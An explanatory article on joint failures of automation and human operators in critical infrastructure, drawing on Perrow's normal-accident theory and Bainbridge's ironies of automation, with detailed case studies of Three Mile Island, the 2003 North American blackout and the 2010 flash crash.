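# How automated systems and human operators fail together in critical infrastructure

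## Why automated systems and their operators fail together

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as electricity, finance, transport and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Definitions vary. In 2001, the US Congress defined it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems* (Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan, 2020), written for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, used a narrower list of energy, transport, water and telecommunications, and treated finance as a sector comparable to infrastructure.

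Automated systems do much of the work in critical infrastructure. An automated system is software or equipment that acts without a human decision at each step, whether or not it uses AI. Examples include a relay that disconnects an overloaded power line and a program that trades shares. An operator is a person who supervises or controls a running system, such as a grid dispatcher, a trader, or a remote assistant who helps driverless cars out of trouble. Operators adjust the automation and take over from it in unusual conditions. The automation determines much of what operators can see and how long they have to act.

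Some of the worst infrastructure failures arise from the mutual dependence of automated systems and their operators, and no single broken part accounts for the damage. Two explanations from the early 1980s still shape how researchers think about these failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his from an accident at a nuclear power plant, and it concerns how the parts of a system connect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at the job that automation leaves for people.

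### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, and pressure in its cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and within seconds the reactor shut down automatically. Up to this point, the plant had worked as designed. But the fuel still gave off heat and needed water around it. The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes.

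The control room had an indicator for this valve, added recently after an earlier failure. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the indicator showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve to open or close it, not the valve's position. The operators saw that the command to open had ended and concluded that the valve was shut. They might have realized their mistake from the heat of the drain pipe downstream, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and they were used to high temperatures there.

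The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. A high level there normally meant that the core was covered. That morning the level climbed even though coolant was escaping through the stuck valve. At first, a pump the operators had switched on was adding water faster than it escaped. Then the coolant heated up and expanded, which helped raise the level further, and later steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer.

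Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw a tank filling up. They had been trained to avoid a completely full circuit, in which pressure is hard to control and equipment may be damaged. About two and a half minutes later, they shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Part of the core later melted. The radioactive releases were small and, according to the NRC, had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

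Falling pressure was evidence against the cutback because it pointed to a leak, and a presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause of the accident. But the rising tank level suggested otherwise, and an official of Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, described the readings as "mysterious". Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same pumps in a similar accident in 1977, and escaped damage because their reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then proposed warning other plants, but the proposal stalled inside the company for months, partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would overfill the circuit. Perrow concludes that most operator errors in such accidents become errors only in retrospect. Similarly, consultants to the NRC traced the human errors to equipment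 design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

In 1981 Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" for the same property. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) treats them as two different properties, and his theory depends on that distinction.

Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. His book's definition, reproduced in the essay *When accidents are normal*, refers to interactions "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not a designer intended them. His later encyclopaedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features of such a system. Its parts are close together and share connections, and its subsystems and controls feed back on one another. Operators get their information indirectly, as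 they did from the pressurizer, and have a limited understanding of the process. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex, because a fault in one stage can affect the other through the heat they share.

A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event quickly forces the next. Processing cannot wait, the steps must follow one order, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare parts, staff and buffers help only where designers provided them in advance, whereas in a loosely coupled system people can improvise.

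Complexity and tight coupling vary independently. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so the people watching it may be unable to stop a failure, but they understand what is happening.

Perrow expects trouble in systems where interactive complexity and tight coupling are both high. He starts from the modest premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment all fail now and then. Safeguards handle most of these failures one at a time, but occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. The interaction can defeat the safeguards, and it also confuses the operators, who tend to assume the situation is familiar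 and act accordingly. With enough slack, they could discover the misunderstanding and recover, but in a tightly coupled system the failures spread before they can.

A normal accident, or system accident, is caused by the unexpected interaction of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow considers these accidents rare but calls them "normal" because, he argues, the system's structure makes them inescapable. He counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own.

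He also defines system accidents narrowly. In his account, the great majority of accidents are component failure accidents, which better design, management or work could have prevented. He excludes the Bhopal chemical disaster, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. Commercial pressure does not make an accident a system accident, though it produces more small failures and so more chances for them to combine.

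According to Perrow's theory, trying harder is not enough to prevent accidents. Extra safety devices create more interactions, and Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancy may do more harm than good. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because the response must be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole. But if those systems are also complex, they need local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both. He proposes redesigning the most dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, scaling them back, or abandoning them. Supporters of High Reliability Theory, a rival school, have more confidence in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level.

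Perrow applies the theory beyond nuclear plants to air transport, including its traffic control and weather information, and to banking and finance. He also limits its reach. Many computers failed at the start of 2000 without causing a general breakdown, which he took as evidence that systems that are tightly coupled internally may be only loosely connected to each other.

### Harm without a broken part

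In Perrow's account, accidents begin with failures, however small. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also describes accidents that arise from interactions among components and can happen without any component having "failed." In her lecture slides *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) calls these system accidents, to distinguish them from component failure accidents. She attributes them to interactive complexity and tight coupling, and adds that computers make the problem worse.

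The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was probably lost in this way. Each landing leg carried a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the craft would not tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software requirements called in general terms for protection against premature signals, but they did not mention this one, which the programmers needed to know about. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of a paper by Leveson, the best guess is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had responded to a touchdown signal as it was supposed to.

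This kind of gap can arise in many places in infrastructure, because the parts come from different companies and serve different purposes. Naghshbandi and colleagues use the term emergent failure for a large disruption of a "system of systems", such as an electricity network, in which no individual system fails, although some may work less than ideally. They point to off-the-shelf software and equipment. Such a product may do exactly what its maker intended but suit the larger network badly, and investigators may never examine it because it lies outside the scope of their inquiry. Checking each part against its specification will not find this mismatch, so hazard analysis also has to examine how the parts interact.

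### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation undermines the seemingly sensible practice of keeping an operator on hand for interactions the designers did not foresee. She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with examples from the flight deck. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

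Designers may automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, but their own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers who try to remove the operator also leave behind the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, typically monitoring the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation. These jobs are hard, and automation has removed the practice that would prepare someone for them.

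Physical control skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent months watching a screen may be a beginner again when the automation fails. By then, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge observes that the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point.

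Operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Lisanne Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with minimal information.

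Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than an operator can, using more information, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

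Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a disturbance holds the readings steady until it can no longer do so, and the operator first sees the trend when it is already beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, which should emphasize general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She saw no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within seconds. A process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Perrow's conclusion is similar, but Bainbridge starts from the limits of human skill and attention. The automated systems that work best may require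 the most spending on operator training because their operators rarely need to step in.

### Terms for recurring problems

Later researchers named several of these difficulties. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in operators who mostly watch automation and must suddenly take over, as when an autopilot disconnects after hours of uneventful cruising and the pilot must immediately fly by hand. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume all is well when the system gives no warning, despite other available evidence. For example, a controller may dismiss a phone call about smoke because no alarm has sounded. Alert fatigue is almost the opposite problem, in which people stop responding to warnings because too many are false, trivial or simultaneous. At Three Mile Island more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Perrow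 reports that the operators had to turn some off.

A race condition is a software fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose two programs read an account balance of $100 at the same moment, and one subtracts $60 while the other subtracts $30. The account ends at $40 or $70, depending on which program saves last, instead of the correct $10. Because the fault appears only with certain timing, a program that contains it can pass many tests.

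In a common-mode failure, parts thought to be independent fail at the same time because they share a component, a rule or a model. Two backup pumps give little protection if both draw power from the same cable, since cutting it stops both. The shared element can also be human. Naghshbandi and colleagues give the example of engineers who all learned the same things and lack newer knowledge of how their combined systems behave.

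In self-reinforcing feedback, the effect of a change pushes the system further in the same direction. When a telephone network is overloaded, callers who cannot get through dial again, which adds to the overload. Such feedback can drive a cascade, in which each failure or automatic response makes further ones more likely. When a line on a power grid disconnects automatically to prevent damage, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too.

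## The North American blackout of 14 August 2003: alarms that failed silently

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a cascade of power line failures spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, with a combined demand of 61,800 megawatts (MW). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The two governments set up a joint investigation on 15 August. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and gave estimates of its cost in the United States ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion.

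### How operators keep a grid stable

Storing large amounts of electricity is expensive, so generation has to match demand at every moment. Power divides among all the available lines, with more flowing along paths of lower resistance, so operators cannot send it down a line of their choice. When a line disconnects, its load shifts to the others, which heat up, expand and sag. If one sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and causes a short circuit.

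Protective relays guard against such faults. A relay measures the voltage and current on a line and opens the circuit breakers if the readings resemble a short circuit. The most common type divides voltage by current, a ratio that falls in a short circuit because the voltage drops and the current surges. Many of these relays also have a backup setting, called zone 3, which covers faults well beyond the far end of the line and acts after a delay of one or two seconds. A badly overloaded line with low voltage can produce the same low ratio, causing the relay to disconnect a line that has no fault.

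Because any line or generator may fail without warning, operators must run the grid so that it can survive losing the most important one. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. After a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one.

Grid operators need software to judge whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line or generator. A state estimator combines measurements from parts of the grid with a mathematical model to calculate voltages and power flows throughout. A second program, contingency analysis, then removes lines and generators from the model and checks whether anything would overload. If the model includes a line that is out of service, the calculated flows will not match the measured ones and the estimator may find no solution.

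FirstEnergy operated the grid in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) operated the one to its south. Each company had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors a wider region and is supposed to catch problems the local operator misses. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 local operating areas, and AEP's was PJM.

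### The monitoring fails first

MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 because its model did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the error and got a good solution by 13:00. He then forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then a tree had knocked out another line, in southern Ohio, and the model did not show that outage either. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service. MISO had no working contingency analysis until 15:41, and full automatic operation did not resume until 16:04.

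Meanwhile, at 13:31, the large generating unit Eastlake 5 shut down near Cleveland, so the area had to import more power over its remaining lines. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis afterwards. Its software could do this automatically, but that feature had had problems since 1995, and staff ran the analysis by hand only when they had doubts about the grid.

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. It was supposed to sound an alert and write a log entry whenever a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. It stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The Register (2004) reported that a team from the manufacturer, GE Energy, went through about a million lines of code and found the fault, a race condition, some eight weeks after the blackout. To reproduce the crash, the team had to insert delays into the program while feeding it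 alarms.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup. The alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure, in which the same program disabled both servers. Both servers sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, although the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

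The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data about FirstEnergy's grid and sending it to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could therefore have found each lost line on their own screens, but only by searching through many displays, which sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh. They had no reason to do this unless they knew the alarms had failed.

### Three lines and many telephone calls

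FirstEnergy lost the first of three important 345-kilovolt lines, Harding-Chamberlin, at 15:05. The line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load when it touched a tree. No alarm sounded in FirstEnergy's control room. MISO received a signal that breakers had opened, but its software did not link the signal to a line. With the line out, the grid could no longer survive every possible single loss, and the 30-minute limit for correcting this began.

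At 15:32, the Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree while carrying 88 per cent of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, and the load on one of them, Star-South Canton, rose from an estimated 82 per cent to 120 per cent of its normal rating. This was still within the line's higher emergency rating, but a tree under that line had already caused two brief disconnections that afternoon. At 15:41 the line disconnected again and did not reconnect.

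The relays had responded correctly to real short circuits. The trees were so tall that the lines touched them while carrying loads that should have been safe. FirstEnergy cleared the land along its lines every five years, a common practice in the industry, and at one site investigators found the stump of a recently removed fourteen-year-old tree in the middle of the strip.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used recordings of telephone calls to reconstruct what people told FirstEnergy's operators while their alarms were silent.

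| Time | Caller | Information | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star-South Canton had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had no record of it. They discussed the call at 14:51 and took it no further |
| 15:19 | AEP | Relay data confirmed the event | The operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem |
| About 15:35 | Two power plants and a FirstEnergy office in Pennsylvania | Voltage spikes and signs of a nearby fault | Operators suspected local distribution lines or another company's grid |
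| 15:36 | MISO | Another line would overload if Hanna-Juniper failed (it already had) | FirstEnergy later claimed to have discovered the first line loss while checking this. Investigators found no evidence in the logs or recordings |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree had hit a line, but the crew named the wrong one | The screen showed power flowing on the line they named |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star-South Canton was out and other lines were overloaded | Operators recognised that the breakers were open |
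| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis-Star, a major line from the south-east, was above its emergency limit | Operators could not confirm this and thought AEP must have lost equipment |

Operators normally learned about trouble from alarms, and on most days no alarm meant no trouble. FirstEnergy's system had no separate warning for a failure of the alarm program itself, although Bainbridge had called for automation that fails obviously twenty years earlier. The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. This fits the definition of automation bias, but AEP's staff also had doubts, and a minute after the 15:19 call they decided to treat their own relay data as a "fluke".

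The operators knew that alarms could fail. One told investigators that this failure did not surprise him, because the alarms were often slow and sometimes failed completely. This knowledge did not prompt anyone to check the alarms that afternoon. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating standards, partly blamed the operators. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) points out that they received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the software.

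Working conditions made the pattern harder to see. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. FirstEnergy's control room had no wall map showing which lines were in service, though many control rooms do. The operators had learned on the job, had never been through a major disturbance and had no simulator training. One log contains an entry about lost alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later.

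At 15:42, an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing was updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". They discussed restarting the whole system, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already in danger and a restart would have taken away the displays they still had. A full restart early the next morning eventually fixed the alarms.

Working alarms would have revealed the first line loss an hour before the cascade, but they might not have been enough to prevent it. Around 15:45, with twenty minutes left, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or cut off any customers to relieve the lines.

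### The last chance to shed load

Shedding load means cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Investigators simulated the effect of cutting 500 or 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. They could not say whether this would have kept the Star-South Canton line in service, because it already had a tree beneath it. But they concluded that a cut on this scale would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star, the line whose failure set off the wider cascade.

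The longer operators waited, the more load they would have had to cut. After the three 345-kilovolt lines disconnected, power flowed onto the smaller 138-kilovolt network, and those lines also began to sag and disconnect. Shortly before 16:06, operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW to bring Sammis-Star down close to its limit and restore adequate voltage, about an eighth of the 12,080 MW that FirstEnergy was supplying at 15:00. The task force treats 16:05:57, when Sammis-Star disconnected, as the last moment when anyone could have averted the cascade.

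Elsewhere in the report, however, the task force warns that by 15:46 even a large cut may have been too late. The simulation tested how much load FirstEnergy needed to drop, not whether its staff could have dropped it in time. FirstEnergy had few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control, and its plan for rotating cuts required people to go out and operate switches. It also had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell. So 16:05:57 is best read as an electrical limit, and the practical deadline was probably earlier.

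AEP and PJM were working on a different remedy, a 350 MW reduction in power sales between regions. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to arrange, and this one would have made little difference, because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to local customers.

### Seven minutes of automatic disconnection

A relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line although it had no short circuit. The line was carrying more than 120 per cent of its rated load at low voltage, which produced the same relay measurement as a distant fault. The disconnection cut the main route for power into northern Ohio from the south-east. Over the next five minutes, relays with zone 3 or similar settings disconnected thirteen other important lines in the same way.

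These relays operated as they were set to. Each protected one line from a possible fault, but together they disconnected lines that the grid still needed. The task force calls them the common mode of failure that sped up the blackout's spread, but not its cause. Overloaded lines can often keep working for a while, and one of the smaller Ohio lines lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load. If the others had stayed connected until they sagged into something, operators might have gained between 15 minutes and an hour to understand the problem and shed load. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on the wind and on the clearance under every stretch of line.

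Until about 16:09, the grid stabilised after each loss. Then the transmission routes across western Ohio and Michigan disconnected, and at 16:10:38 so did the last high-voltage line along the southern shore of Lake Erie. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could then draw power only through Ontario. Power surged around the lake from Pennsylvania through New York, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 MW. Generators lost step with one another. Within seven seconds, relays had cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid, and it soon broke into smaller islands.

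Inside an island, demand has to match whatever generation is left. Automatic equipment shed thousands of megawatts of load to restore the balance, but many generators were set to disconnect before this could work. At least 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power because their island had nearly enough generation to meet its demand. The sequence from Sammis-Star took about seven minutes, and most of the damage came in the last three, too fast for control room operators to intervene.

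Voltage fell as the lines became overloaded, but investigators found that voltage collapse did not drive the cascade. The Iberian blackout of 2025, by contrast, spread through excess voltage. The investigators tested their account of the 2003 blackout with a model that advanced in steps of a quarter of an electrical cycle, or 240 per second. The model closely matched the recorded flows up to 16:10:40, so their explanation of later events is less certain.

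### Mandatory standards

The grid already had rules against much of what went wrong. NERC identified seven violations of its standards, including FirstEnergy's failure to make the system safe again after losing its first line. Compliance was voluntary, and NERC relied on peer pressure to encourage it. But NERC had no standard for keeping trees away from lines, and no detailed requirement for testing critical monitoring software.

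The task force made 46 recommendations. The most important, in its view, was that the US Congress should make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. The two governments extended the task force's mandate by a year to follow up on the recommendations, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first of them became enforceable in the United States in June 2007.

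The effect of the standards is hard to measure. Large blackouts were rare before 2003, so a run of years without one is weak evidence that they work. The standards also coincided with other changes, such as MISO's completion of its state estimator. Inspectors can check the distance between a tree and a line fairly easily, but it is harder to check whether an operator whose screen shows no alarms will believe a caller who reports that a line is down.

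## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs reacting to each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent on the day, amid worry about Greek government debt, when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staffs published a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. The selling program at the centre of the report followed the instructions its user had chosen, and no one has found a bug in it, unlike the alarm software in Ohio in 2003.

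### The contract and the people who trade it

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price today for a trade they will settle later. The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 in May 2010. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if the market falls, its gain on the contracts offsets its loss on the shares.

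All E-minis trade on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), while shares trade on many competing exchanges. News about the whole market tends to affect E-mini prices first.

Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from those who want to sell now and sell to later buyers, earning a small difference in price on each trade. High-frequency traders often do similar work by computer, making far more trades and holding each position very briefly. In the E-mini, neither group had any duty to keep buying.

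Neither high-frequency traders nor market makers want to hold large positions. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They picked out the accounts that kept their positions small and regularly brought them back down, and divided these into high-frequency traders and market makers. Over the four days, the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

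A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Heavy trading is often a sign of liquidity, but an unreliable one when the market is under stress. If five traders pass the same ten contracts around in a circle, they generate fifty contracts of volume without finding a buyer who will keep them.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

At 14:32 Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The official report does not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Earlier that year, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a comparable trade, using both manual selling and programs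 that took price and time into account.

High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs trade on price differences between equivalent assets, so they bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold the matching shares or a fund that tracks the index. This spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

From about 14:41, the high-frequency traders began to sell the contracts they had bought. There were too few longer-term buyers, so the traders sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before 14:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. By then, offers to buy in the E-mini totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

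At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading for five seconds. The exchange's computer stops matching trades if the next batch of triggered orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 14:45:33 and soon began to rise. The pause gave the market a little of the slack that Perrow says is missing from tightly coupled systems, but five seconds is so short that most of the new orders probably came from programs too.

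The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, at more than twice its earlier pace, while prices were climbing. The pace of selling therefore cannot explain the fall on its own, and the number of traders willing to buy must have mattered a great deal.

### How a volume rule can speed itself up

According to the joint report, the program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. A small calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, apart from the 9 per cent.

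Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume. Fast traders resell each of the program's contracts *k* times within the same minute, first among themselves and finally to a longer-term buyer. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume in that minute is 10,000 + (1 + *k*)*S*, and in the next minute the program sells 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + *k*)*S*].

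| Resales per contract | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
| 11 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | Keeps rising |

Each contract the program sells adds 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts to its sales a minute later, where *k* is the number of times the contract is resold. With five resales that is 0.54, so the effect fades and the selling rate settles at about double what it would have been without this feedback. Above roughly ten resales the figure exceeds 1, and the rate grows until the program runs out of contracts or the market changes.

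On the day, the program averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute up to 14:45, which at 9 per cent implies a total volume of around 30,000 a minute. The feedback was real, but its strength is uncertain because *k* cannot be calculated from these figures. Volume was also rising because other investors were frightened, and a program that follows volume would have sped up for that reason too.

A price limit would have broken the loop. If the program in the bottom row had been set to stop selling once the index fell below a chosen level, and the index had done so after two minutes, the program would have sold 2,772 contracts and then paused, however much volume rose. A time limit would have helped by slowing the sales, since 75,000 contracts spread over five hours comes to 250 a minute.

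Both instructions have a drawback, because a fund that stops selling in a falling market is left without the hedge it wanted when it has most reason to want one. A price limit on this one order would probably have made the fall in the E-mini smaller, but it would not have applied to other sellers. How much smaller depends on what everyone else would have done, which is hard to work out after the fact. Researchers can test such rules in simulated markets.

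### From the index to single shares

The worst prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares all day had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that someone could check the data and the firm's risk. Some firms then resumed trading at wider margins or in smaller amounts, some tried to trade by hand, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

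Each of these precautions made sense for the firm that took it, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Meanwhile, falling prices set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions, often from small investors, to sell if a share drops to a certain price. Once the ordinary offers to buy were gone, these orders were filled at "stub quotes". Market makers had to post prices at all times, so when they did not want to trade, they offered to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, expecting no one to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been worth around $40 and traded at one cent.

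Between 14:40 and 15:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 14:40 levels. In preliminary slides from that May, the SEC (2010) counted 326 securities with cancelled trades, and almost 70 per cent of those securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. Market makers price it using the prices of the shares it holds, so when those prices are doubtful, the fund is hard to price too.

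The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed electronic trading in a share whose price was moving too fast and gave its market makers time to find buyers. But other exchanges kept trading the same share at full speed, so orders could go there instead. Orders could not avoid the CME's pause this way because E-minis traded only on the CME.

People made relatively few decisions while prices were falling. The most important human decision came before 14:32, when someone at the fund company chose a selling rule with no price limit. From then on, programs set the pace of the sales, resold the contracts, triggered the stop-loss orders and paused the E-mini, while people at trading firms decided whether to switch their systems back on. People at the exchanges later decided which trades to cancel, setting the threshold at 60 per cent from the normal price. A purchase at a third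 of a share's normal price was therefore cancelled, but one at half the normal price was not. Traders did not know the threshold during the crash, so a firm that stepped in as a buyer could not be sure which of its trades would stand. If it had already sold those shares on at a higher price, a cancelled purchase could leave it with a loss.

### The dispute over causes

The joint report describes the large sale as the event that set off the crash, at a time when traders were already nervous and liquidity was thinning. The CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash, had called the decline in the futures "orderly" and the rebound in the largest S&P 500 ETF uneven by comparison. CME had an interest in defending the futures market, which it runs, but it was right that the most absurd prices occurred in shares and ETFs, not in the E-mini.

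Nanex, a market data company, objected that the fund's program had never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, the fund had only offered contracts and waited for others to take them, which puts less direct pressure on the price. A study of the fund's own trades, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of its orders waited for buyers and half traded at once. This weakens Nanex's argument, but it also shows that the fund was not simply selling at any price.

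The role of high-frequency traders has been harder to settle, and Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described it over the years. In their December 2010 draft, they suggested that these traders had made the fall worse. In the May 2014 version, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by "demanding immediacy" ahead of others. In the abstract of the article published in 2017, they said only that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

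In ordinary trading, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and sell as they fell, while market makers did the opposite. On the three days before the crash, prices also rose in the second after high-frequency traders bought, and stayed up for at least twenty seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with theories in which the fastest traders trade against prices that slower traders have not yet updated. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. This is evidence that high-frequency traders did not panic or withdraw, but their usual trading could still have added to the fall when there were few other buyers.

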